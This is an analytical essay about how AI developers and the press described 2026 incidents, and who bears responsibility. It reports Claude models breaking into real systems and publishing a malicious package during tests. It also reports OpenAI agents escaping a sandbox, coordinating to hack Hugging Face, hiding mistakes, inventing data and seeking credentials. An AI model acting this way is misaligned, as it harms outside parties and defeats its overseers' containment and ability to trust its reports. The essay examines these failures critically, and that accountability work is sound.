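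The models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a made-up company and found a real website with the same name. Over four runs, it took passwords and other credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four, it eventually recognised that the system was real and continued anyway.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

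Anthropic judged these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that passes tasks to a model and carries out its commands.) Anthropic listed precautions that it and Irregular could have taken, such as checking for internet connections beforehand and watching the logs during the tests. It also conceded that Mythos 5, in going to such lengths to publish the package, fell short of how it wants its models to behave.

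The judgement is convenient for Anthropic, which sells the models and can replace a faulty test environment. It also fits the Opus runs poorly. Anthropic says that when a model recognised a real system, it kept going because it assumed the system was part of the challenge, but by the company's own account the model reasoned that way in only two of the four runs.

Blaming the set-up can also leave people out. Anthropic writes that "a misconfiguration left the machines" connected to the internet and traces this to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, but doesn't explain who misunderstood what. It is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is in line with the blameless postmortem, an engineering review in which staff look for causes and avoid naming culprits so that people will report mistakes freely. The practice has a good record in engineering, but it isn't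 designed to establish who should answer to outsiders.

Anthropic's post also uses many verbs that critics of human-like language dislike. It says Claude "believed" that it was in a simulation and "convinced itself" that it still was. But such language does not always draw attention away from the developer. A reader who learns that Claude held a false belief will ask where it came from, and it came from Anthropic's instructions.

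Anthropic used different verbs for a competitor's models than for its own. It wrote that OpenAI's models had "escaped" their test environment, while its own "accessed the internet via an open path". The contrast is fair, since OpenAI's agents had to exploit a flaw and Anthropic's did not. The press did not always preserve this distinction. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, wrote that the Claude models "broke out", although Anthropic denies that any of them deliberately tried to escape. The neuroscientist Anil Seth erred in the other direction. In a BBC interview that Ahmed quotes, he claimed that the agents in the Anthropic case were doing "exactly what human beings told them to do", but nobody had told Opus 4.7 to continue once it recognised a real company.

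By September OpenAI was blaming itself more openly. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, report that the company's models had hidden mistakes, invented data, looked for leaked credentials and uploaded files to public websites. OpenAI attributed the incidents to insufficient security controls and to its models improving faster than it could have predicted. Kai Chen, who leads research on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that "there are also things internally that we can change and improve".

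| Statement in 2026 | How the company describes the AI | What it gives as the cause or the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 21 July | Models "hyperfocused" on solving the test | A need for better alignment, protections during tests, and monitoring |
| Anthropic, 30 July | Claude "believed" that real systems were simulated | A misconfiguration and a misunderstanding with a contractor |
| OpenAI, 26 August | Models "circumvented controls" | Models "operating under reduced safeguards" that took misaligned actions |
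| OpenAI, 16 September, in Fried and Sabin | Models concealed mistakes and sought credentials | Insufficient controls, and models that improved faster than expected |

The August statement comes closest to what the critics describe. In it, OpenAI wrote that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". That phrase compares the models' actions with their tasks rather than with their developer's intentions, so even the definition of misalignment leaves out the developer. The September explanation leaves out the developer to a lesser degree, because Chen said that "model capabilities have grown faster than we expected" without mentioning that anyone trained the models.

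### The dispute over "AI civilizations"

The most heated argument about wording began with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to Hurley's *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (2026), on 29 August he published what he called a plain English account of the two long reports on the Hugging Face case. It opens with the claim that "three consecutive secret AI civilizations" arose at OpenAI over three months and were wiped out. By a civilization he meant a group of agents that shared a message board. The first arose during training, the second attacked Hugging Face, and the third found the old board after 13 July and broke into OpenAI's own systems. He compared two coordinating agents to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great. Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) picked out other phrases, including "brave comrades" and "kamikaze watchers".

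Seth called the essay "dangerously misleading". Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* reports his concern that such language could draw attention away from OpenAI's "lax sandboxing and evaluation protocols" and persuade some people that the agents are conscious and deserve legal rights. The economist Christian Catalini wrote that the agents had not wanted to escape or sacrifice themselves, and told readers to "Follow the money". He argued that AI companies are in a race, and that anything that slows their work, including security, runs against their strongest incentive.

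Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, pointed out that neither report contains the word "civilizations", and that OpenAI had attributed the same events to reward hacking and extreme persistence. She made the same complaint about the word "labs", which makes profit-seeking companies sound like scientific institutions.

Patel replied in an addendum that the agents called themselves a "collective", and that he saw no value in avoiding words like intention and motivation when the behaviour is "impossible to make sense of without these concepts". Goedecke adds in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* that treating agents as human-like is a better way to predict what they will do.

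These replies work well for some of Patel's words and badly for others. One agent posted assignments and other agents carried them out, so "coordinated" describes behavior anyone can check in the transcripts. "Delighted" and "brave" attribute feelings to the agents but don't help predict what the agents will do. The agents did write about sacrifice, but this is weak evidence of feelings, because developers train these models on text written by people, and the models would probably use such words whether or not they felt anything. "Civilization" suggests a people with a history, but the group that attacked Hugging Face lasted about five days.

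Some of the support for the term "agent civilization" came from inside OpenAI. The Blaze's *Now they’re saying the AIs built ‘secret civilizations’* (2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher known as Roon, who called it an "apt and correct term" because the models had developed technology together and engaged in forms of trade. An article by VUB, a university in Brussels, about its professor Ann Dooms claims that OpenAI encouraged the human-like framing. Roon's remark is consistent with that claim, but a researcher's opinion is weak evidence of a company's policy, and OpenAI's July statement uses much drier language.

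Whether Patel excused the company is less clear than his critics suggest. In the same essay he describes AI training as "kinda sloppy", calls OpenAI's grader "lazy", and complains that nobody independent has investigated how agents took control of a research cluster inside the company. He also says in his opening that humans at OpenAI were mostly unaware of what was happening. The Blaze's columnist observed that almost none of the outrage was about that, which supports the critics, though it is one writer's impression of an argument on social media. Experiments can test how such wording affects readers' judgements of blame.

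Robert Hart took up the dispute in The Verge's *The rise of AI ‘civilizations’ and the fall of corporate responsibility*. He wrote that, depending on whom one asks, the attacker was either OpenAI, after it lost control of its own tools, or a succession of AI "civilizations". He argued that word choices can move responsibility for the incident from the company to the AI it built. His own wording shows that it is hard to assign responsibility to the company in a few words. "Attacked by OpenAI" would suggest that the company set out to break into Hugging Face, so Hart had to add that it had lost control of its tools, because nobody at OpenAI had chosen that target.

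## The argument that the language hides company decisions

Hart's complaint, that word choices can move responsibility from a company to its AI, is the conclusion of an argument that critics rarely spell out. Written as steps, it goes like this:

1. Words such as "rogue", "misaligned" and "escaped" present the AI as the one that acted.
2. Readers and investigators then look mainly at how the model behaved, and less at what managers decided.
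3. The decisions they overlook were causes of the harm, and the company could have decided otherwise.
4. So the wording shields the company.

Critics can support the first step by counting words in reports of an incident. The second step is about what people do after reading, so critics need to compare people who read different accounts of the same event, or investigations that started from different questions. For the third, they need a record of who decided what and some sign that a better choice was available at the time. Even if all three steps are true, the conclusion follows only if a company that gets less attention is also held less accountable. To show that, critics would have to point to a question nobody asked or a penalty nobody imposed.

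### Blaming the computer before AI agents

*Accountability in a Computerized Society*, a 1996 paper by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, describes four obstacles to holding anyone accountable for harm caused by computer systems. It discusses cases such as the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose faulty software gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The four obstacles are: many people contribute to a system, so no single person seems responsible; developers treat bugs as inevitable; software companies claim ownership of their programs but deny liability for them; and people blame the computer.

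Nissenbaum granted that blaming the computer can be reasonable, since the computer is often a cause of the harm. But she worried that once people have one explanation, they tend to underestimate what humans contributed, and nobody has to answer for the injury. This second step of the argument doesn't depend on any view about whether machines have minds.

Her point about bugs also applies to misalignment. If everyone accepts that some failures are unavoidable, a developer can present its own failure as bad luck. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, wrote a week after the company's disclosure that AI developers had long expected such an incident and that the best engineers still don't know how to prevent one. This could serve as an excuse for OpenAI, but it could equally be a reason the company should have been more careful about where it ran the test.

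In *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017), Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio gave the name "sociotechnical blindness" to the failure to see the part people play at every stage of designing and deploying an AI system. They traced some of it to the word "autonomy". Engineers use the word for a program that runs without step-by-step human control, but other people may take it to mean that the machine is free to choose its own goals, as a person is.

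In March 2023, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues made a similar complaint about an open letter that warned about AI and called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The four had co-written the 2021 "stochastic parrots" paper, which described language models as stitching words together by probability without reference to meaning. They argued that the letter's language exaggerated what the systems could do and made them sound human, while the actual harms came from the acts of people and corporations. Since then, critics have often treated warnings about dangerous AI and companies' publicity as parts of the same problem.

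### The argument in 2026

Nguyen and colleagues address their version of the argument to the officials now investigating OpenAI. They think companies would like those officials to treat liability as a new and exceptionally hard problem. They warn that investigators who begin by asking why the model behaved as it did "risk building the company's defense for it", because the company can then present the incident as something nobody could have anticipated. Nguyen and colleagues want investigators to begin with the conduct of whoever developed and ran the system.

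Their report for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy replaces "misalignment" with "AI model hazards". It describes these as "conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards" that a company can be held accountable for, so an inquiry would start with the safeguard that failed. Safety engineers use "hazard" for a condition that can lead to harm, such as an unguarded blade, and they expect whoever controls the workplace to deal with it.

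Nguyen and colleagues also write that there is no evidence that the agents "could not be controlled". Nothing in the record shows that control was impossible, but several of OpenAI's controls did fail, and when one of them stopped an agent on 9 July, the agent found another way out. Their argument is stronger when they describe a talk by OpenAI's researchers at the Black Hat conference. The researchers advised other organisations to work harder than their adversaries at finding their own vulnerabilities, although OpenAI's own agents had found two flaws in its package server before its staff did.

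Eryk Salvaggio, in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, uses "the system from nowhere" to mean describing an AI system without the decisions that built it. He objects to the word "rogue", pointing to the disabled safeguards, the impossible tasks and the indirect route to the internet, and he thinks "off leash" fits better. He also objects to "1,200 agents" because it suggests many separate systems, when it was one model run 1,200 times. He is nearly right, since only a few agents ran on a second model. The distinction matters because a bad habit from one training run can turn up in every copy. But the copies did not all behave alike, and a few refused to take part.

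In an essay in The Contrarian, a political newsletter, Houser borrows the writer Dan Davies's term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that lets people in an organisation pass responsibility along until nobody has it. An airline creates one when passengers can complain only to a gate attendant who can't change the policy. Houser calls superintelligent AI the ultimate accountability sink, because the more people discuss what such a machine might decide one day, the less they discuss what its makers are choosing now. The comparison fits talk about the distant future better than the July intrusion, where everyone knows which company ran the test. Houser also asks why OpenAI aimed the weapon and pulled the trigger, but nothing on record suggests that anyone at OpenAI aimed at Hugging Face.

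Some critics also cite company decisions that had little to do with the harm. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) contrasts the companies' disclosures of misalignment with what their chief executives don't mention, including the industry's support for the Trump administration's AI policy and an OpenAI military contract worth up to $200 million. Neither caused the break-in, so they don't support the third step, though readers may well want to know about them when judging the industry's motives.

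The argument is not limited to one political side. *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026), published on the conservative site Townhall, draws on an analysis in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists to argue that human judgement was at fault. It also complains that Congress and the press treat AI as an apocalyptic force and use it to justify expanding government authority. Its account of the human decisions is inaccurate, which shows that an article stressing people's role can credit them with knowledge they didn't have. It says engineers watched the model exploit vulnerabilities and let the experiment continue to see what it could do. Staff did let a run continue on 27 June after seeing agents misuse the package server, but their motive is unknown, and OpenAI did not notice the July attack until it was over.

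### How well the steps hold up

Many accounts do present the AI as the actor. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites a BBC headline in which OpenAI "says its AI went rogue". OpenAI gave a clearer example in a post on 25 September, which Higgins (2026) reproduces in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*. OpenAI wrote that AI agents "sent training and evaluation data to third-party services when they shouldn't have". In 53 known cases, the data included images that people had uploaded. OpenAI's wording makes the agents the subject of the verb and also describes them as having broken a duty, although the duty to look after users' images belonged to OpenAI.

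Other accounts draw attention to the company. Time's headline on the July intrusion was *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). NPR's report *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (WNYC) uses the word "rogue" but says OpenAI blamed its models, which might make a reader suspicious of the company. Critics sometimes attribute the word to the wrong people. TechRadar's *Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame* claims that in many cases the responsible companies called their own models rogue, but OpenAI had not done so in its July statement.

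A small example shows how the second step could work. One heading in OpenAI's August report describes the intrusion as "driven primarily by the activity" of a highly capable internal research model, which is a claim about causes. The Western Journal's *OpenAI Program Escaped, Went on Hacking Spree, Exposed Other Company’s Confidential Info* turned this into a claim about blame, the kind of shift Nissenbaum had feared: the internal model "carried most of the blame, the report states".

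Most experts who commented on the case did not make this mistake. Three days after OpenAI's disclosure, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing pressure on the company to publish more. Higgins later listed Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, among the people who spread panic, because Hobbhahn had asked what to expect of future models if this one could not be contained. But Hobbhahn also held the developer responsible, telling Scientific American: "You’re building the AI. You have to be able to contain it."

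The critics' best evidence about investigators is the outside review by METR and Redwood, which did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) says the reviewers were "specifically disallowed" from pursuing that question, a stronger claim than the reviewers' own description of a scope agreed with the company. On either account, OpenAI's control over access explains the omission better than vocabulary does, because a company that can decide what outsiders see can keep its managers' decisions out of a review whatever words the reviewers use.

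Officials with legal powers may still pursue the company rather than the model. In October a panel in Washington met under the title "AI Rogue Agents: Who's Liable When They Act on Their Own?", the kind of question Nguyen and colleagues distrust. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) quotes the answer of Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official: "The lawyers aren’t coming for the model; they’re coming for your company". The other panellists were less sure that existing law covers every case, especially where nobody intended what an agent did.

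The third step is the strongest. Several of OpenAI's decisions were probably causes of the intrusion, and there is good evidence that it had alternatives. Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped develop ExploitGym, told ZDNET that the benchmark comes with its own sandbox, including proxies that restrict which outside services an agent can reach. The ZDNET article, which SoylentNews reposted, explains that companies can substitute their own sandbox. OpenAI could therefore have used a safer design, which might have had flaws of its own but would have started with tighter restrictions.

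OpenAI also had reason to expect agents to depart from their instructions. The computer scientist Cal Newport quotes ExploitGym's finding that agents "frequently" succeeded through a vulnerability other than the one they had been given. He also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had used increasingly aggressive training methods to catch up with Anthropic, and had been warned that this could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident". Staff were reportedly "unsurprised" when one happened. If that reporting is accurate, it is some of the most damaging evidence against the company, because it concerns what people knew beforehand. However, Newport's account is second-hand, and he doesn't identify who gave the warning or who received it.

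Critics have the least evidence for their conclusion. None of them identifies a penalty that OpenAI has avoided because people called its models rogue, and some people who use the most dramatic language want new penalties. Higgins criticises Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, for posting that the agents "selected a leader" and "had kamikaze agents". The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Lieu had helped introduce a bill that would fine large AI companies up to $20 million a day if they failed to report incidents or could not shut their systems down. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the policy institute IAPS, describes AI systems as "increasingly autonomous" and recommends that the government oversee models that companies use only internally.

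This evidence better supports a narrower conclusion, that the wording may change what a company has to answer for without letting it escape responsibility altogether. A company whose staff misjudged an alert faces a charge of carelessness, while one whose models were too capable to contain faces new rules but can present itself as a victim of its own success. Kate Klonick, a law professor, makes roughly this argument in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), saying that fear of uncontrollable machines leads lawmakers to the wrong remedies.

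### Three claims in one sentence

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, made this argument in a September PBS interview, *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026). She said that attributing autonomy or intent to OpenAI's models "where it doesn’t exist" is "a convenient framing" for the company, because it lets OpenAI absolve itself while presenting its models as powerful and unstoppable.

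Khlaaf claims that the models have no autonomy or intent, that talking as if they did leads people to excuse the company, and that OpenAI talks this way because it wants that result. Higgins makes the first two claims, as does Bernard Montel, an executive at the security company Tenable, whom TechRadar interviewed. Tenable sells protection against the kind of engineering failure Montel blames.

The claim about audiences can be true even if the other two are false. When a bank employee secretly runs up enormous losses, newspapers call him a rogue trader. He clearly has intentions of his own, and his employer may not have chosen the phrase. Readers can still focus so much on his character that they never ask who set his limits or ignored the alerts. Similarly, even if an AI system had all the agency people attribute to it, and journalists called it rogue without prompting from its developer,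 readers might still overlook the developer's decisions.

Conversely, a company could deliberately use misleading words about a machine with no agency and still deceive nobody. A critic who cares about accountability therefore needs only the claim about the language's effects, which experiments can test.

Critics make their case harder to defend when they argue for all three claims together, because opponents can refute the weakest and think they have answered the rest. Casey Newton does something like this in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, written in the week after the disclosure. Yet he concedes the claim about effects almost in passing when he writes that attributing intent to models "risks absolving those people of their own roles in causing harm".

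### Whether the agents acted on their own

Higgins takes the firmest position on machines, writing that AI cannot think for itself or act independently, and that "rogue" implies independently deciding to do something prohibited. In September he cited cases in which OpenAI's agents, sent to collect ordinary data, used hacking techniques when they had trouble with websites. He infers from a post by Sam Altman that the company had not forbidden this. In October he applied the same reasoning to the Hugging Face case and concluded that either the agents had permission to reach the site or OpenAI had built its restrictions badly.

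Bad restrictions contributed to the attack, but some agents joined it after writing that it was outside their task. The agents also developed procedures that nobody had given them. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* mentions personal mailboxes, a system of holds and vetoes, and cryptographic signatures that agents introduced after some of them began impersonating others. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a security researcher at Georgetown University, told NPR that the system carried out the hack "all by itself, as far as we can tell". The agents were "independent" in the sense that they acted without anyone's instruction.

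Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* offers a more careful denial. It defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals. The agents broke out of their containment to do better at an assigned task, so on this definition they were obeying, and whoever set the task remains responsible. The essay's writer had earlier proposed testing for agency by whether a system can refuse a task on the basis of its own values or interests. But the essay also reports that a minority of the agents refused to join the attack because they considered it unethical. The writer could answer that those values came from OpenAI's training and so were not the agents' own, but this would need further argument, since people also get their values from somewhere.

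Much of this disagreement comes from the different things people mean by "rogue". The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) defends the phrase "gone rogue" because the agents reached Hugging Face "without the knowledge or approval of any human". It adds that the models never copied themselves out of OpenAI's computers. In this sense, the word is accurate and doesn't imply that the agents had a will or a grudge. It also leaves open whether OpenAI acted responsibly, because its staff could have known more than they did.

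If the machine had no agency and did only what people put into it, as some critics claim, then somebody must have put in the attack. Higgins suggests that OpenAI didn't forbid hacking because it wanted to see whether its agents would try it, and Houser's trigger metaphor also implies intent. There is no evidence of such an intention. The evidence better supports a charge of carelessness, which can be true even if the machine had agency. The more an agent can do without instructions, the more care its developer should take before running tens of thousands of copies.

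Newport comes close to this position. He regards talk of malicious intent as nonsense and blames OpenAI's "sloppiness". He argues that everyone in the industry knows language models produce unpredictable plans, yet OpenAI connected one to powerful tools without enough precautions. A reader replied to his post that nobody can dismiss a hack of this scale as sloppiness, because it was a textbook case of misalignment, which doesn't require malice. Both can be right, because OpenAI was careless with a system that was liable to pursue its task in harmful ways.

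Newton accuses many sceptics of "denialism", saying they use arguments about words to avoid thinking about what the models can do. He compares them to climate deniers who accuse scientists of being motivated by money. His opponents are mostly users of the social network Bluesky. One told him that the only intent comes from the prompt. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

The charge fits some published critics. Newport reassures most readers that there is "not much to personally worry about", and Townhall treats the case as a reason to doubt the alarm in Congress. It doesn't fit Nguyen and colleagues, Khlaaf or Klonick, all of whom want closer scrutiny of AI companies.

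Newton thinks that AI companies are responsible for what their models do and that the models are not fully under their makers' control. The second point is a problem for Khlaaf's claim that basic engineering could have "perfectly prevented" the incident. Better isolation would probably have stopped this attack, but it would not have removed the habits that OpenAI's training had rewarded. A later model with the same habits might find a flaw in the better isolation too. The word "rogue" can hide the company's carelessness, but a description that mentions only the carelessness can leave out this risk.

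### The confession as an advertisement

Klonick also argues that companies benefit from this language. She writes that OpenAI's July statement described models so capable and determined that they got out, rather than negligence or a badly configured sandbox. "The apology doubles as an advertisement", she writes. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, so the victim became a user of defensive tools built on the kind of model that had attacked it. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public.

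Klonick connects this with "criti-hype", the technology historian Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about its products. Such criticism advertises the products' power even as it warns of their dangers. Vinsel coined the term mainly to describe academics and journalists, and Klonick extends it to a company describing its own failure. OpenAI's conduct at Black Hat partly supports her view. According to Higgins, Michael Dalton, who leads product engineering at OpenAI, called the incident a "watershed moment for computer security" and said that fully automated attacks "are real now".

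Journalists can spread such a story without meaning to help anyone. Media researcher Johannes Klingebiel says in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the story works as storytelling because reporters are on deadline. He paraphrases OpenAI's message as "it went rogue, so it’s not us to blame, it’s the model". This is his interpretation, and the July statement did mention that OpenAI had run the test without its usual safeguards.

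Newton calls the idea that the attack was a marketing stunt "ridiculous", because the models hacked one of OpenAI's own partners and law enforcement became involved. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Klonick quotes, also insisted that the attack "was not a marketing pitch". Klonick doesn't think OpenAI staged the break-in either, but she thinks the company told the story to its own advantage afterward.

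Newton disputes this version too, because he doubts that any benefit from looking powerful could outweigh the risk of having a model that nobody can control. Klonick's own essay contains evidence for him, since she quotes Jake Williams, a security specialist, asking why any business would trust OpenAI with sensitive data again if the cause was a failure of its controls. But Newton is comparing the incident with no incident, and by 21 July OpenAI could only choose how to describe what had already happened. For a company that sells AI models, attributing the incident to extremely capable models is much better than attributing it to a badly run test network.

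That gives OpenAI a motive, but it doesn't show that anyone there acted on it. Its staff may have emphasised the models' abilities because other companies needed to know what they might soon face. Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, the company that was the victim, sounded more impressed than OpenAI did. He called it "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously".

### The record that OpenAI published

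If "hide" means keeping the facts secret, much of the accusation against OpenAI fails, because the company published so many of its decisions. Its 38-page August report includes the alerts that the company received and did not act on. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they pieced together their list of failures from OpenAI's own disclosures.

The argument may still hold as a claim about emphasis. The headings of the August report present the research model as driving the intrusion and OpenAI as having "detected the unexpected model behavior and investigated". The section on lessons for security begins with the growing capabilities of models, though it also includes a heading on the need for robust and independent controls. A reader who skims only the headings will learn that OpenAI investigated, but not that its staff had let an earlier run continue after an alert.

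It is also unclear how much credit OpenAI deserves for publishing. Hugging Face had already reported the break-in to law enforcement and suspected a leading AI company, so staying silent would have been risky. Outsiders have since found activity that OpenAI had not made public. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* relays a Reuters report, based on the work of six independent investigators, that OpenAI's agents had used ten more websites to leave messages for one another. Some of these sites belonged to private individuals, including a chemistry site run by a teacher. OpenAI replied that its review was continuing and that it was prioritizing more serious cases.

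David Krueger, who founded a group that opposes the race to build more powerful AI, told Common Dreams in July that he would celebrate OpenAI "when they stop putting my life at risk". After the August report, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI credited OpenAI with improving its security. He then argued, in remarks quoted by The Western Journal, that the report "makes the case against self-monitoring better than we ever could". OpenAI had described its models as hard to control, and he cited that description in asking Washington for rules the company could not ignore.

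## The reply that misalignment is the developer's own failure

People who use the word "misaligned" answer the critics by appealing to its meaning. A system is misaligned only if it differs from what its developer intended. The developer chose the objective, ran the training and decided when to let the system act, so calling the system misaligned means that the developer failed to make what it set out to make. Calling a new car's wheels misaligned likewise faults the manufacturer and doesn't imply that the wheels have intentions.

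This argument defends "misaligned" better than it defends "rogue", which doesn't imply such a comparison. Many writers use the two words together. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), calls the Hugging Face intrusion a clear example of misalignment and also says that one of the models "went rogue".

CNAS also defines misalignment slightly differently, as AI systems pursuing objectives in ways their deployers never intended. A deployer is whoever puts a system to use. OpenAI was both developer and deployer in July, so the difference didn't matter then. But if a hospital bought a model and gave it careless instructions, the model could be misaligned with the hospital's intentions while working as its developer intended. The reply therefore depends on the definition that refers to the developer.

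The reply also needs care with the word "failed". A surgeon whose patient dies has failed to save the patient, but she may have done nothing wrong. Similarly, misalignment shows that a developer did not get the system it wanted, but whether the developer is to blame depends on what it knew and what precautions it took. Specialists also share a definition of "misaligned" that other people may not know. A newspaper reader who has never seen it may think the word describes the machine's character, and the critics' argument is about such readers.

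### Going ahead without knowing how

In a stronger version of the reply, the developer is to blame because it was reckless. Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious risk without a good enough reason. If a developer knows that it has no reliable way to make its systems do what it intends, and builds and runs them anyway, it is knowingly taking a serious risk with other people's safety. Competition may or may not be a good enough reason to take that risk, but the developer would still be taking it knowingly.

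Several people who have worked inside AI companies say that developers do know. Toner calls their long-standing expectation of an incident like July's an "open secret". She also says the leading companies are trying to build machines that can outthink any human without knowing whether they will be able to steer them. But she doesn't conclude that the intrusion was nobody's fault, and she thinks the companies' conduct matters. She compares them to laboratories that handle deadly pathogens and plants that handle toxic chemicals, where regulators oversee internal operations as well as products. Her proposals include testing the best internal models every quarter and, eventually, something like the examiners that regulators station inside major banks.

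Six weeks after her article, on 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Coxon thought staff at OpenAI had not understood how much was at stake. He thought staff at Anthropic did understand, but were racing to be first because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

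Two people still at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) and isn't clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

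This is hard to read as publicity. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares were due to vest, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Hubinger and Marks still work for the company, but saying publicly that it has no plan is unlikely to help sell its products.

But according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to beat a competitor, though he feared that it would come under pressure to do so. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, rather than fake, and objected to private companies making such decisions alone. His testimony is good evidence that people at these companies see the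 danger and carry on, but it doesn't identify a precaution that either company skipped.

The harshest critics of the developers are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who have warned about misalignment for many years. A description of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), refers to chief executives who "throw caution to the wind". In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, they compare these executives with bridge engineers, who aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25%. Even the lower figure is ten thousand times the engineers' limit. If a bridge had that chance of killing one person, Yudkowsky and Soares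 write, it would be "closer to a homicide than to normal engineering practice".

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the engineers calculate their figure while Amodei was guessing. They think this makes matters worse, because people who can't calculate a risk have no grounds for assuming they have overestimated it. They make no exception for companies with a reputation for safety. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, on the same website, they call the more cautious companies "still reckless" and criticise Anthropic for changing its voluntary commitments when it could not meet them.

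But they also deny that unusually reckless people run these companies. They blame ordinary optimism and a culture that has got used to extreme risk, and they suspect that some executives don't fully believe their own warnings. If that is right, "careless" would describe those executives better than "reckless", because someone who doesn't really believe in a danger isn't knowingly running the risk. Still, an executive who has put the risk at 10 to 25% in an interview can hardly claim to have been unaware of it.

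Some people who hold this view share Olson's objection to the word "labs". *Stop calling them labs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends "AI companies" instead.

One can accept the accusation without sharing the fear behind it. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, treated the employees' statements as an indictment of their company. In a follow-up, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he denied that Anthropic or OpenAI can build superintelligence. These positions are compatible, because a man who aims at a crowd and pulls the trigger of a gun he believes is loaded does wrong even if the gun is empty.

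Most of these statements concern future systems and the end of humanity, so they don't show that OpenAI was reckless in July. The case for that rests on more modest evidence. CNAS cites a METR finding that at least one in six of leading models' successes on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating. It also cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which every leading model cheated or tried to. A developer that knows its models behave like this has to rely on containment rather than their good behaviour. By 5 July OpenAI knew that agents had taken over the server that connected its sandboxes to the rest of its network. It fixed the flaw they had used and resumed testing two days later. Resuming the tests is more damning than having trained a misaligned model, because by then OpenAI had fresh evidence that both the models and the containment could fail. The repair counts in OpenAI's favour,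 but the company seems to have trusted it too much.

### When the objective is wrong

The reply works best when the developer wrote the wrong objective. CNAS describes a model whose task was to prevent sorting errors in a list. It deleted the list, since an empty list has no errors. Anyone who hears that this system was misaligned will probably ask who wrote its objective.

How much blame people deserve depends on where they use the model, even if it is equally misaligned in each case. If the list was a test file, the mistake was harmless and even useful, because the engineers learned something. If someone had connected the same model to a hospital's patient records, that person would be more to blame than the person who wrote the objective.

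### When the objective is right and the goal is wrong

Elon Musk's company xAI wants its chatbot, Grok, to seek the truth. Musk has admitted that Grok was "too eager to please and be manipulated". Grok has also sometimes answered as if it were Musk, which the company did not want. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, also from If Anyone Builds It, recounts that xAI eventually had to instruct Grok not to look up what Musk, the company or Grok had said on controversial topics. Yudkowsky and Soares argue there that training an AI for truth-seeking doesn't reliably make it care about truth. Outsiders can't tell whether Grok shows only this problem, because xAI may also have used a poor measure of truth-seeking.

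If the measure was sound, xAI did not get the system it intended, and "misaligned" is an accurate description. A critic who blames the company would have to show that it should have expected the problem. Developers often can't predict the particular goal a system will learn, but that is a weak defence on its own, because researchers have known for years that training can produce goals nobody meant. Drug companies can't predict every side effect either, so they run trials before selling a drug. For the same reason, a developer should test in many different situations, limit what a new system can reach, and be ready to withdraw it.

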